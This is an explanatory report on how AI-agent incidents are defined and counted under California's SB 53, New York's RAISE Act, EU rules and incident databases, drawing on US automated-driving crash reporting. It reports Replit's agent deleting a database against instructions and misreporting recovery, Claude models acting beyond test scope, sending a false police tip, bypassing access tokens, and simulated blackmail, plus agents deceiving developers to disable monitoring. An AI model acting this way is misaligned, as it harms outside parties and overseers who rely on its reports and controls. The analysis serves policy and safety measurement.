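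| Incidents involving smaller foundation models | Reports encouraged | No provision |
| Developer follows an approved federal reporting rule | Need not also report to California | Must send New York copies |
| Annual public summaries begin | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer may then have to report the same incident to both New York and California, so adding the two states' totals would count it twice. If California later approves a federal rule as a substitute, its total could fall because companies have started reporting elsewhere.

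The public won't be able to sort the reports by whether an agent was involved. Both laws specify four items for the reporting system to collect: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. None of them covers autonomy or tools. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information.

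The item about internal use addresses one problem with the EU's rules, the dispute over whether they cover agents that escape from tests. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model. Most kinds of critical safety incident can happen before release, and the exception for tests applies only to incidents involving deception.

### Most Claude models are under the threshold

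In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, which is the most important figure for these laws. Some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI can do.

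The figure is relevant only if Anthropic counts operations roughly as the laws do. Both laws count the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. If a model used 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, its total of 1.1 × 10^26 would make it a frontier model. In a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company's figure includes training after the first run. Reinforcement learning therefore probably doesn't bring these models above the threshold.

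Successive updates are harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later releases two updates, each adding 2 × 10^25. The first update brings the total to 9 × 10^25 and the second to 1.1 × 10^26, so the second is a frontier model even though no single run reached the threshold. It is unclear whether Anthropic adds up its updates this way. A model that crosses the threshold through an update would cause a series break in incident reports, much as a designation can under the EU's AI Act.

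The table shows which agent incidents a developer would have to report under either law.

| What the agent did | Model above 10^26 | Model at or below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a company's database, costing it $2 million | No | No |
| Carried out an unsupervised cyberattack that did $1.2 billion in property damage | Yes | No |
| Escaped its user's control and injured one person | Yes | No |
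| Deceived its developer to turn off monitoring during internal use, materially raising catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Did the same in a test designed to provoke deception | No | No |

California would encourage the developer to report the three serious incidents in the last column but would not require it. Both laws would also exclude a death caused by a robotaxi unless a frontier model was involved.

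The threshold hardly affects the reporting of ordinary agent failures, because the harm requirement already excludes them. Suppose a developer's agents have 1,000 incidents in a year. Five meet the harm requirement, but three of those involve models below the threshold, so the developer must report two. Without the threshold, it would have to report all five, and the other 995 would still go unreported.

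The share of models covered by "most Claude models" can differ from the share of Claude agents' work that those models do. If a company has ten models and seven are below the threshold, the other three could still handle 80 percent of its agents' tool calls. Anthropic has not released a breakdown of this kind, and outsiders can only guess which models are above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that the larger Mythos and Fable models are above it and that several of the Opus models are below.

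### Compute or capability

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can apply it in advance. Before a training run starts, a company can estimate how many operations it will take and set up a reporting process if it needs one, but it can't know everything the finished model will be able to do. A compute threshold also avoids having to define an agent, and whether the law covers a model doesn't change each time a customer connects a new tool.

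California's legislators wanted to keep track of the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies with less advanced ones. They recognized that the law's definition would become outdated, so SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The department must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

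The threshold does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much Anthropic used. Before the disclosure, a researcher who relied on those estimates would have overcounted the Claude models that the laws cover.

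The threshold will also exclude increasingly capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, and slightly more efficient training would put that model outside both laws.

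McCandlish similarly said that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up AI research, IT之家 reports. Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible, since companies seldom ask for rules that would affect them more than their competitors.

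McCandlish also said that the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Even a lower threshold might not have covered it. There is no sign that the attack injured anyone or did $1 billion in damage, so the developer would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls.

Scoping laws by capability would fit agents better, because the damage an agent can do depends heavily on its tools and permissions. A small model that can move money may be more dangerous than a much larger one that can only write text. NIST's question about whether a system can make persistent changes outside itself would distinguish the two, and an inspector could often answer it from a list of the system's tools. But a law based on that question would also cover a huge number of ordinary office agents, and their developers may not know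 what permissions each customer has granted.

Measuring a model's capability is no easier. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. Under a law that used only this measure, two models could get the same score even if only one had later been trained as a coding agent.

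Using both tests is probably the most practical option. With a compute threshold, large developers would know in advance that they must be ready to report, and regulators could add a smaller model if tests or incidents showed that it was dangerous. This would close the gap that Anthropic's disclosure revealed. States still would not get a count of agent incidents unless they also lowered the harm threshold, because a developer whose agent caused a $2 million loss by deleting a database would not have to report it.

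## Crash reports for automated driving in the United States

Companies that make or operate automated vehicles in the United States must report crashes under rules that depend on how autonomous the vehicle is. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued these rules as a Standing General Order in June 2021 and has amended them three times. A company may have to report a crash that only dents a bumper if the car is a robotaxi, but not if it is a private car with driver assistance.

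### The line between Level 2 and Level 3

The order relies on a scale from SAE, an engineering standards body, that grades driving automation from 0 to 5.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automated driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or brakes and accelerates, but not both at once | Stays fully engaged in driving |
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates at the same time in some circumstances | Stays fully engaged in driving |
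| 3 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits, such as one city | Rides as a passenger within those limits |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) groups Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems (ADS) and treats Level 2 driver assistance separately. It does not cover cars with only Level 1 automation or below.

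The order classifies a prototype by what the finished system is meant to do, so a prototype robotaxi counts as an ADS even with a safety driver on board. A car with Level 2 assistance also has a person behind the wheel watching the road. Feng and colleagues' scale for software agents is based on the user's role, so it might put the two cars at the same level.

Brooks (2026), testifying to Congress for the Center for Auto Safety, argued that Levels 2 and 3 have a lot in common, since both need a person who can take full control within seconds. The model of car also doesn't show whether a crash belongs in the driver-assistance or ADS category, because the same model can appear in both. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records* lists a Tesla Model Y crash from September 2025 with driver assistance engaged, while Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported a Model Y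 crash that Tesla had filed as an ADS crash.

### Which crashes companies must report

A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. An attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement, even if the system rejected it. The crash must also involve a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, so near misses aren't reportable. An automated vehicle that brakes suddenly and contributes to a collision between two other cars counts as involved in the crash, even if it hits nothing itself.

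The harm thresholds are lower for ADS.

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to a hospital for treatment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| An air bag inflates | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
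| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, if another vehicle hit it | No report | No report |

In September 2026, a car rear-ended a Waymo robotaxi that had stopped at a red light in Atlanta. According to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a passenger alleged a moderate injury, and Waymo reported the crash under the rule for less severe ADS crashes. That rule does not cover Level 2 assistance, so if the stopped car had been using it, the manufacturer would not have had to report the crash.

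The different thresholds also affect the national totals. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the agency would receive 3,704 Level 2 crash reports and 5,425 ADS reports a year, although Level 2 systems are on millions of vehicles and ADS fleets are far smaller. Of the ADS reports, 2,615 would be monthly reports of minor crashes, which companies would not have to file under the Level 2 thresholds.

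PrimeVitasAI, a company that commented on the order, wanted NHTSA to extend reporting to businesses that charge fares for Level 2 rides. NHTSA replied that the requirements for the most serious crashes are already nearly identical whether or not anyone pays. A paid Level 2 service would still not have to report most minor crashes, so it would report fewer crashes than an ADS service with the same record.

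### What changed in 2025

The third amendment, which took effect on June 16, 2025, introduced the $1,000 threshold. Before then, companies reported ADS crashes with any property damage. The amendment also stopped requiring Level 2 reports for crashes whose only qualifying result was a tow-away. Companies no longer have to file updates when they have nothing new to add, and usually only one company has to report each crash.

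The $1,000 threshold could remove many crashes from the ADS total because other vehicles often hit robotaxis. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analyzed crashes that companies reported under the earlier rules. In at least 856 of 1,305 light-vehicle crashes with the ADS engaged at impact, something hit the automated vehicle from behind, sideswiped it or backed into it. Such crashes are now exempt if they cause little damage and no injury. But the effect may be modest, because the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Public Comments* (2026) warned that even a fender bender can cost more than $1,000 on a car covered in sensors.

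NHTSA also changed its charts to sort crashes by the system companies say was *engaged*, rather than the system they say was *equipped* on the vehicle. A crash involving a car that has an ADS but was using only Level 2 assistance would therefore move from the ADS chart to the Level 2 chart.

These changes created a break in the data series, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* keeps the data from before June 16, 2025, in a separate archive. Waymo (2025) uses the federal data in its own safety statistics and published notes on how it had adjusted for the new rules.

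### The first and latest counts

NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) on Level 2 systems lists 392 crashes reported through May 15, 2022. Tesla reported 273, or 70 percent, followed by Honda with 90 and Subaru with 10. The companion *Summary Report* (2022) on automated driving systems (ADS) lists 130 crashes. Waymo, Transdev and Cruise reported the most.

For mid-2026, Torque News counted 825 ADS incidents in NHTSA's data: 697 for Waymo, 41 for Avride, 32 for Zoox and 18 for Tesla. It attributed all 825 to these four companies, but their figures add up to 788, so the total probably includes others. The increase from 130 to 825 doesn't measure a change in safety, because the reporting rules changed and robotaxi companies expanded in the meantime.

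Missing information affected the first count of fatal crashes. The Level 2 report showed six and left out a seventh because the company had not reported whether the car had an ADS. Injury severity was known for only 98 of the 392 crashes. Eleven crashes were known to be serious or fatal, which is 11 percent of those 98 but 3 percent of all 392.

### Why the counts can't rank manufacturers

When NHTSA released the first data, it gave several reasons for caution and warned that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another." But The Drive made that comparison in its headline, *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems*.

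Companies differ in how much they know about crashes. Some manufacturers receive data from their cars almost immediately, while others depend on customers to tell them. A company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it, although an unverified allegation counts as notice. If two manufacturers each had 100 reportable crashes, and one learned of 90 while the other learned of 30, the better-informed company would appear three times as dangerous.

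Ford, for example, learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated both crashes, found that Ford's remote data programs didn't transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an air bag inflating. The board has since recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes.

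The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so Waymo's 697 incidents can't be turned into a rate from the reports alone. In 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage because the order is an early warning system for safety defects, not a way to produce "comparison scorecards." That choice is reasonable for defect investigators, who may need to act on a single alarming crash, but less helpful to someone deciding which robotaxi to ride in.

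Several companies, such as the vehicle's manufacturer, software developer and operator, may also report the same crash. For this reason, the companies' counts in the first ADS report added up to more than its total of 130 crashes. The 2025 amendment reduced the duplication, and NHTSA gives matching reports a shared incident number, but the number can be missing or wrong. Deseret News confused crashes with reports when it described the first Level 2 data as 367 crashes and 392 reports. NHTSA had counted 392 crashes, 25 of which had no date or happened before July 2021.

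Even without duplicates, crash records need filtering before researchers can compare them with human driving. In a study of Level 4 vehicles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) excluded 25 percent of the unique records because a person was driving, the event wasn't on a public road or there was no crash. It then excluded 78 percent of the remaining crashes because they were less severe than the crashes people typically report to police. Together, these exclusions would leave about 165 of every 1,000 unique records.

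### One parking lot crash under different rules

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) quotes a report about an automated car that stopped in a parking lot because another vehicle was backing up. The other vehicle kept coming, so the automated car's operator took over and reversed. The other vehicle still hit the front of the automated car, then drove away.

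In a hypothetical crash, the operator took control 10 seconds before the impact, the damage came to $3,000, and nobody was hurt. The table shows how the duty to report changes when one or two facts or rules change.

| Change | Report |
|---|---|
| None | Monthly, as an ADS crash |
| The engagement window is 5 seconds | None |
| The car has Level 2 assistance | None |
| The car has Level 2 assistance and an air bag inflates | Within 5 days, as a Level 2 crash |
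| The damage is $800 | None, though it was reportable before June 2025 |

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, wants NHTSA to count only crashes in which the system was engaged within the last 5 seconds, to match a United Nations regulation. NHTSA prefers a 30-second window because handing control to a person takes time, and because drivers can be confused about whether they or the system are in control. With a 5-second window, a system could disengage 10 seconds before a crash, too late for the driver to avoid it, and the crash would not appear in the data.

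In Wiacek's data, 132 of 1,437 light-vehicle ADS crashes (9 percent) counted only because of the 30-second rule, as the system was no longer engaged at impact. The share fell from 39 percent in 2021 to 4 percent in 2025 because most of the cars in recent crashes had no safety driver who could take over.

The choice of window affects the trend. Reported light-vehicle crashes rose nearly sevenfold, from 65 in the second half of 2021 to 434 in the first half of 2025. If only crashes with the system engaged at impact had counted, the total would have risen about tenfold, from roughly 40 to 412.

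IIHS recommends recording the exact SAE level in use immediately before impact and whether the system was engaged in the 30 seconds before it. This seems better than shortening the 30-second window, because researchers can filter a broad dataset but can't recover crashes that nobody reported.

Outsiders currently often can't make that distinction, because companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. Torque News reported that Tesla's 18 ADS reports all contained the same 47 words, while Zoox described its crashes in detail. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records. A system counts as "engaged" if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so readers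 who can't see the description may not know whether it was still on when the car crashed.

### What carries over to software agents

Software agents also hand work back to people, so a count of their incidents needs a rule for when the agent's involvement ends. Suppose a coding agent writes a faulty script and an employee runs it the next day, deleting a database. A 30-second window would exclude the deletion, while a one-week window would include it. The right length is debatable, but a published rule would let different people count the same case the same way.

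Separate categories could also work for agents. A regulator might require reports of even minor damage from agents that act without approval, but only reports of serious harm from agents that wait for a person to approve each action. As with cars, the two totals would not be comparable, because one category would include many more minor incidents.

The Agent Incident Registry depends on journalists and security researchers, and mandatory reports would reduce that dependence. NHTSA's order names 106 companies, which face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Naming everyone responsible for software agents would be harder, since any business can connect a model to its own tools. A legal duty also wouldn't guarantee complete data, because an agent's developer, like Ford, may not learn that anything went wrong until a customer complains.

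The SAE levels are harder to adapt because they describe a single task, driving. An office agent might draft contracts, issue refunds and edit a database in one afternoon, with a different amount of supervision for each. Its failures are also harder to see than a crash, which usually leaves damage and often involves another driver who can complain. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the recipient may be the only one who knows about the mistake.

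AI agents also have no good equivalent of miles driven. The amount of work in a tool call varies, while a mile is the same distance for every car. Miles do differ in risk, and IIHS wants companies to report mileage by location because a mile in city traffic is riskier than one on an empty road.

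## Five incidents counted under each scheme

There is no common rule for counting failures of software agents, like NHTSA's for crashes, so one total can include an event that another omits. Of five well-known events since 2022, the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident clearly covers four, the OECD's covers two, and California's SB 53 covers none.

### What happened

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database at SaaStr, a business community for software founders, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The AI Incident Database reports that the agent also produced fake data and wrongly said a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) nevertheless describes the data loss as permanent.

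EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. It could have let an attacker obtain a user's private data without the user clicking anything. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed it (SiliconANGLE, *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025). *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence of malicious use.

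In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code to break into organizations and collect intelligence. The group targeted roughly 30 companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it when Anthropic told them 81 days later.

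The oldest case began in November 2022, when a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline didn't allow such claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

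### The count

The table applies the EU and California rules to every event, regardless of when or where it happened. It shows only whether each event meets the definition, because a company does not always have to report an event that meets it.

| Event | AIID incident | OECD incident | Agent Incident Registry | Anthropic's tool-based definition of an agent | EU serious incident | SB 53 critical safety incident |
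|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Yes: a company lost data | Yes: damage to property | Yes: the agent acted | Yes: it ran commands | Unclear: depends on how lasting the loss was | No: no injury or catastrophe |
| EchoLeak | Unclear: no known attack | No: a hazard | Yes: a demonstrated flaw | Yes: it could search a user's mail and files | No: no known harm | No: no injury or catastrophe |
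| GTG-1002 | Yes: intruders took data | Yes: harm to the organizations' property and rights | Yes: an attack in the wild | Yes: it ran software tools | Unclear: depends on what the intruders took | No: no known injury or catastrophe |
| False police tip | Yes: a near miss | No: at most a hazard | Yes: a safety failure | Yes: it browsed and sent a form | No: nobody acted on the tip | No: no injury or catastrophe |
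| Air Canada advice | Yes: a customer lost money | Unclear: a small financial loss | Unclear: may lack an agent mechanism | No: it only answered questions | No: the loss was small | No: no injury or catastrophe |
| **Yes / no / unclear** | **4 / 0 / 1** | **2 / 2 / 1** | **4 / 0 / 1** | **4 / 1 / 0** | **0 / 3 / 2** | **0 / 5 / 0** |

The AIID, registry and Anthropic columns each have four clear cases. The AIID's definition covers Air Canada and leaves EchoLeak in doubt, while the registry's rules do the reverse. Anthropic's column has the same four cases as the registry's, but it shows only whether the system was an agent, so a harmless session would also get a "yes."

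Some cells are based on records and others on the wording of the rules. The registry has entries for Replit and EchoLeak. It couldn't have included the false tip, which Anthropic disclosed about a month after the researchers froze the data. The AIID has incidents for Replit and GTG-1002. It also stores an article on EchoLeak, BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), but doesn't appear to link it to an incident, whereas it does link The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) to one. The editors may consider EchoLeak an "issue," their term for a harm that hasn't happened yet.

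Whether the Replit incident belongs in the EU column depends on whether SaaStr recovered its data, which the databases describe differently. The AIID's account of a delayed recovery suggests that it did, in which case SaaStr probably suffered no serious harm to property under the Commission's draft guidance. The case for counting the incident is much stronger if the loss was permanent. The AIID's version is probably more reliable, because the OECD's description comes from a language model that summarizes news.

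Air Canada's chatbot may not have been an AI system under the EU's definition, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the chatbot only followed such rules, the "yes" in the AIID column would also be doubtful.

### Who acted in the espionage campaign

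Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work" in GTG-1002's campaign, and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It based these figures on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at rates of several operations per second, faster than anyone could type prompts. This is good evidence that software was running most of the steps. But Anthropic didn't publish a formula for turning those patterns into percentages, or say what unit of work it used.

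The AI's share of the work depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and the operators divided the work. Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes in the first, and Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes in the second. The AI's share in these examples would be between 86 and 99 percent if measured by time and close to 100 percent if measured by requests. It could be zero if measured by the most important decisions, because people chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to attacking, and decided which stolen data to keep. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Anthropic's figure of perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

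Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. People had built the software that coordinated the attacks, and they had to check the results because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. Much of that work may have happened outside Anthropic's logs. If the logs contained 90 hours of work by Claude and 10 by people, counting another 50 unlogged hours that people spent on preparation and checking would lower the AI's share from 90 to 60 percent.

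The estimate also changed as others repeated it. The AI Incident Database says the group automated "80–90% of multi-stage intrusions," which a reader could take to mean that eight or nine in ten intrusions were fully automatic. Ars Technica's headline uses only the top of the range, though the article reports that outside researchers were much more measured about the campaign's significance.

GTG-1002 still counts as an agent incident, because Claude Code carried out actions even if people directed them. MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalog of cyberattack methods, says human operators used Claude Code agents that executed the operations. The Agent Incident Registry would probably record that the agent acted, perhaps with its flag for debatable cases. But a database that counts only harms an agent caused on its own initiative would exclude the campaign.

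Under California's definition, the operators' approvals might have kept the campaign from counting as a catastrophic risk even if it had done more than $1 billion in damage. The operators were the attackers, so their supervision didn't make anyone safer.

### Incidents during testing and internal use

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to a real police site during an automated exercise for Anthropic. The case for counting the event is that outsiders bear the consequences whether or not a company calls the activity a test. An investigator who followed the tip would have lost as much time as if a customer's agent had sent it.

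But a test can differ from ordinary use in ways that make failures more likely. Few customers would ask a model to make up tasks on random web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions." The failure is therefore partly due to how Anthropic designed the exercise, though a sensible person would not have read those instructions as permission to make up a witness account.

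Test conditions were even more unusual in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. That percentage is not an estimate of how often this happens in customer sessions.

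In four earlier incidents, Claude models broke into outside systems during evaluations that another company had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for such cases that produced very different rates.

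| Search | What it covered | Transcripts | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access | About 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| After the fourth incident | Many kinds of evaluation, training and agent logs | About 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although both searches found mostly the same incidents. The broader search included very many transcripts in which the model probably had no way to reach an outside system. The first denominator is therefore closer to real exposure, but it was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set that included the fourth incident.

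The broad search is still useful as a check for missed cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. It found no other incidents as severe as the four. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check relies on a Claude model to recognize misconduct by Claude models.

Unlike testing, giving an agent real work inside an AI company is much like customer use, so a failure there belongs with deployment incidents if the denominator includes employees' sessions. Anthropic's October report combines evaluations and internal use, and groups unintended actions into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a fee or access token, and using link shorteners to avoid limits on fetching pages. The company says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. The four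 kinds describe what Claude did, so they don't separate incidents in evaluations from those in internal use.

Suppose an AI company's agents have 20 incidents in 10 million customer sessions, 5 in 500,000 employee sessions and 10 in 100,000 test runs. The rates per million are 2 for customer sessions, 10 for employee sessions and 100 for test runs. Dividing all 35 incidents by customer sessions alone gives 3.5 per million, which overstates the customer rate by 75%. Leaving out the tests would hide 10 incidents that may have affected outsiders.

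### When nobody was harmed

Whether EchoLeak counts as an incident depends on whether demonstrations should count. Its severity score of 9.3 out of 10 doesn't settle this, because the score measures how much damage an attack could do, not whether one took place. *The Agent Incident Registry* includes EchoLeak but marks it as demonstrated, so readers can exclude it. A database with a single "incident" label can only include EchoLeak alongside actual attacks or omit it.

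The OECD's monitor has not always distinguished hazards from incidents. Its entry *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) covers another set of Copilot flaws that researchers had identified. The summary describes privacy violations the flaws could cause, but the machine-written explanation below it calls the case a "realized" attack. EchoLeak is a hazard under the OECD's definition, but a language model that read the news coverage might have called it an incident.

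The monitor even includes events that took place entirely inside a laboratory. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) covers simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail and cheating under pressure, with no harm in the real world. EchoLeak fits better in a database of near misses, because the flaw was in a product people were using and an attacker could have found it before Aim Security did. The simulations are evidence of what a model might do, but nobody outside the laboratory was exposed to them.

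Counting demonstrations also makes dates ambiguous. A chart could place EchoLeak in January 2025, when Aim Security found it, or in June, when the public learned of it. The flaw may have existed before January. The Air Canada case has a similar gap, since the bad advice dates from 2022 and the ruling from 2024. With only five events, moving these two would noticeably change a yearly or quarterly chart.

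### What each column would say about risk

Suppose a country's AI systems perform 10 million tasks in a year and 500 events occur, 100 similar to each of the five cases. An analyst who estimated risk from one column of the table would get one of these rates.

| Scheme | Events counted | Events per million tasks | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 400 to 500 | 40 to 50 | Harm and near misses from any AI |
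| OECD incident | 200 to 300 | 20 to 30 | Actual harm from any AI |
| Agent Incident Registry | 400 to 500 | 40 to 50 | Agent-related events, including demonstrations |
| Anthropic's definition | 400 | 40 | Events involving an AI with tools, harmful or not |
| EU serious incident | 0 to 200 | 0 to 20 | Serious harm, depending on two unclear cases |
| SB 53 | 0 | 0 | Injury or catastrophic risk |

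The low figure in each range excludes the events marked "unclear", and the high figure includes them. An insurer using the AIID might set aside money for twice as many claims as one using the OECD's definition. The AIID's count would include 100 false tips that cost nobody anything, while the OECD's might omit 100 customers who overpaid for flights.

Anthropic's row needs a different denominator. If 6 million of the 10 million tasks were conversations with chatbots that had no tools, only 4 million were agent tasks, and the rate becomes 100 per million. This still isn't a rate of harm, because a quarter of the events counted are demonstrations.

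The zero for SB 53 is the easiest count to misread. When nothing happens in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For 10 million tasks, that is 3 catastrophes per 10 million. If each did $1 billion in damage, the expected loss could be as high as $300 per task. The $300 is not an estimate, but a year without a reportable incident would not rule it out. A count of smaller failures might give regulators earlier warning, if small failures share some causes with large ones.

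### Disagreement about "agent" and about "incident"

In the EchoLeak case, Fortune (2025) called Copilot an AI agent, SiliconANGLE called it a generative AI tool, and the registry graded it as an assistant because it was responding to a user's request and had no continuing task of its own. The choice of word does not affect the count under the OECD's definition of an incident, which excludes EchoLeak because it did no known harm.

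In the next table, each row uses a stricter definition of an agent than the row above it, and each column uses a different definition of an incident. Each cell gives the number of the five events that meet both definitions.

| What counts as an agent | AIID | OECD | EU | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that takes input and responds | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| An AI system with tools | 3 or 4 | 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
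| An AI system that took consequential steps without approval for each one | 3 | 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 |

Changing the definition of "agent" changes the total by at most two, while changing the definition of "incident" can reduce it from five to zero. An analyst who wants comparable figures for these cases should therefore check a publisher's definition of "incident" before its definition of "agent."

Five famous events are too few to establish a general rule, but the registry's full data show the same pattern. Counting only events in which a generative system acted removes 31 percent of the registry's records, and then requiring realized harm removes 76 percent of the rest.

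The order reverses in a general collection such as the AIID, where the definition of "agent" affects the count more than the harm test does. The agent tag covers only a small share of incidents there, so a modest change in what editors call an agent could double or halve the total. Most of the other incidents caused harm or nearly did, so the harm test would remove few of them, but a looser definition of "agent" could add hundreds involving automated decision systems or chatbots like the one that misled Moffatt.

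## What to record so that agents can be tracked

Publishers could make their counts comparable by all adopting one definition of an AI agent. Alternatively, they could record the properties that the definitions depend on, such as a system's tools and permissions, and let readers apply any definition later as a filter. Statistics should include these properties because people count agents for different reasons and the definitions keep changing. A law that requires reports still needs a fixed definition.

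### The case for each approach

The EU AI Act's reporting deadlines can be as short as two days, so a company has to know right away whether the rule applies and can't wait for researchers to compare several definitions. It should also be able to find out before it risks a fine. The US crash-reporting order works partly because it uses a single boundary, between Level 2 and Level 3.

A single definition is also easy to use, because an executive can answer one survey question about agents but may not know which permissions each agent has. If governments don't choose a definition, companies will, and CSIS warns that industry is writing most of the first draft. A vendor can then describe a powerful system as a simple assistant to avoid scrutiny.

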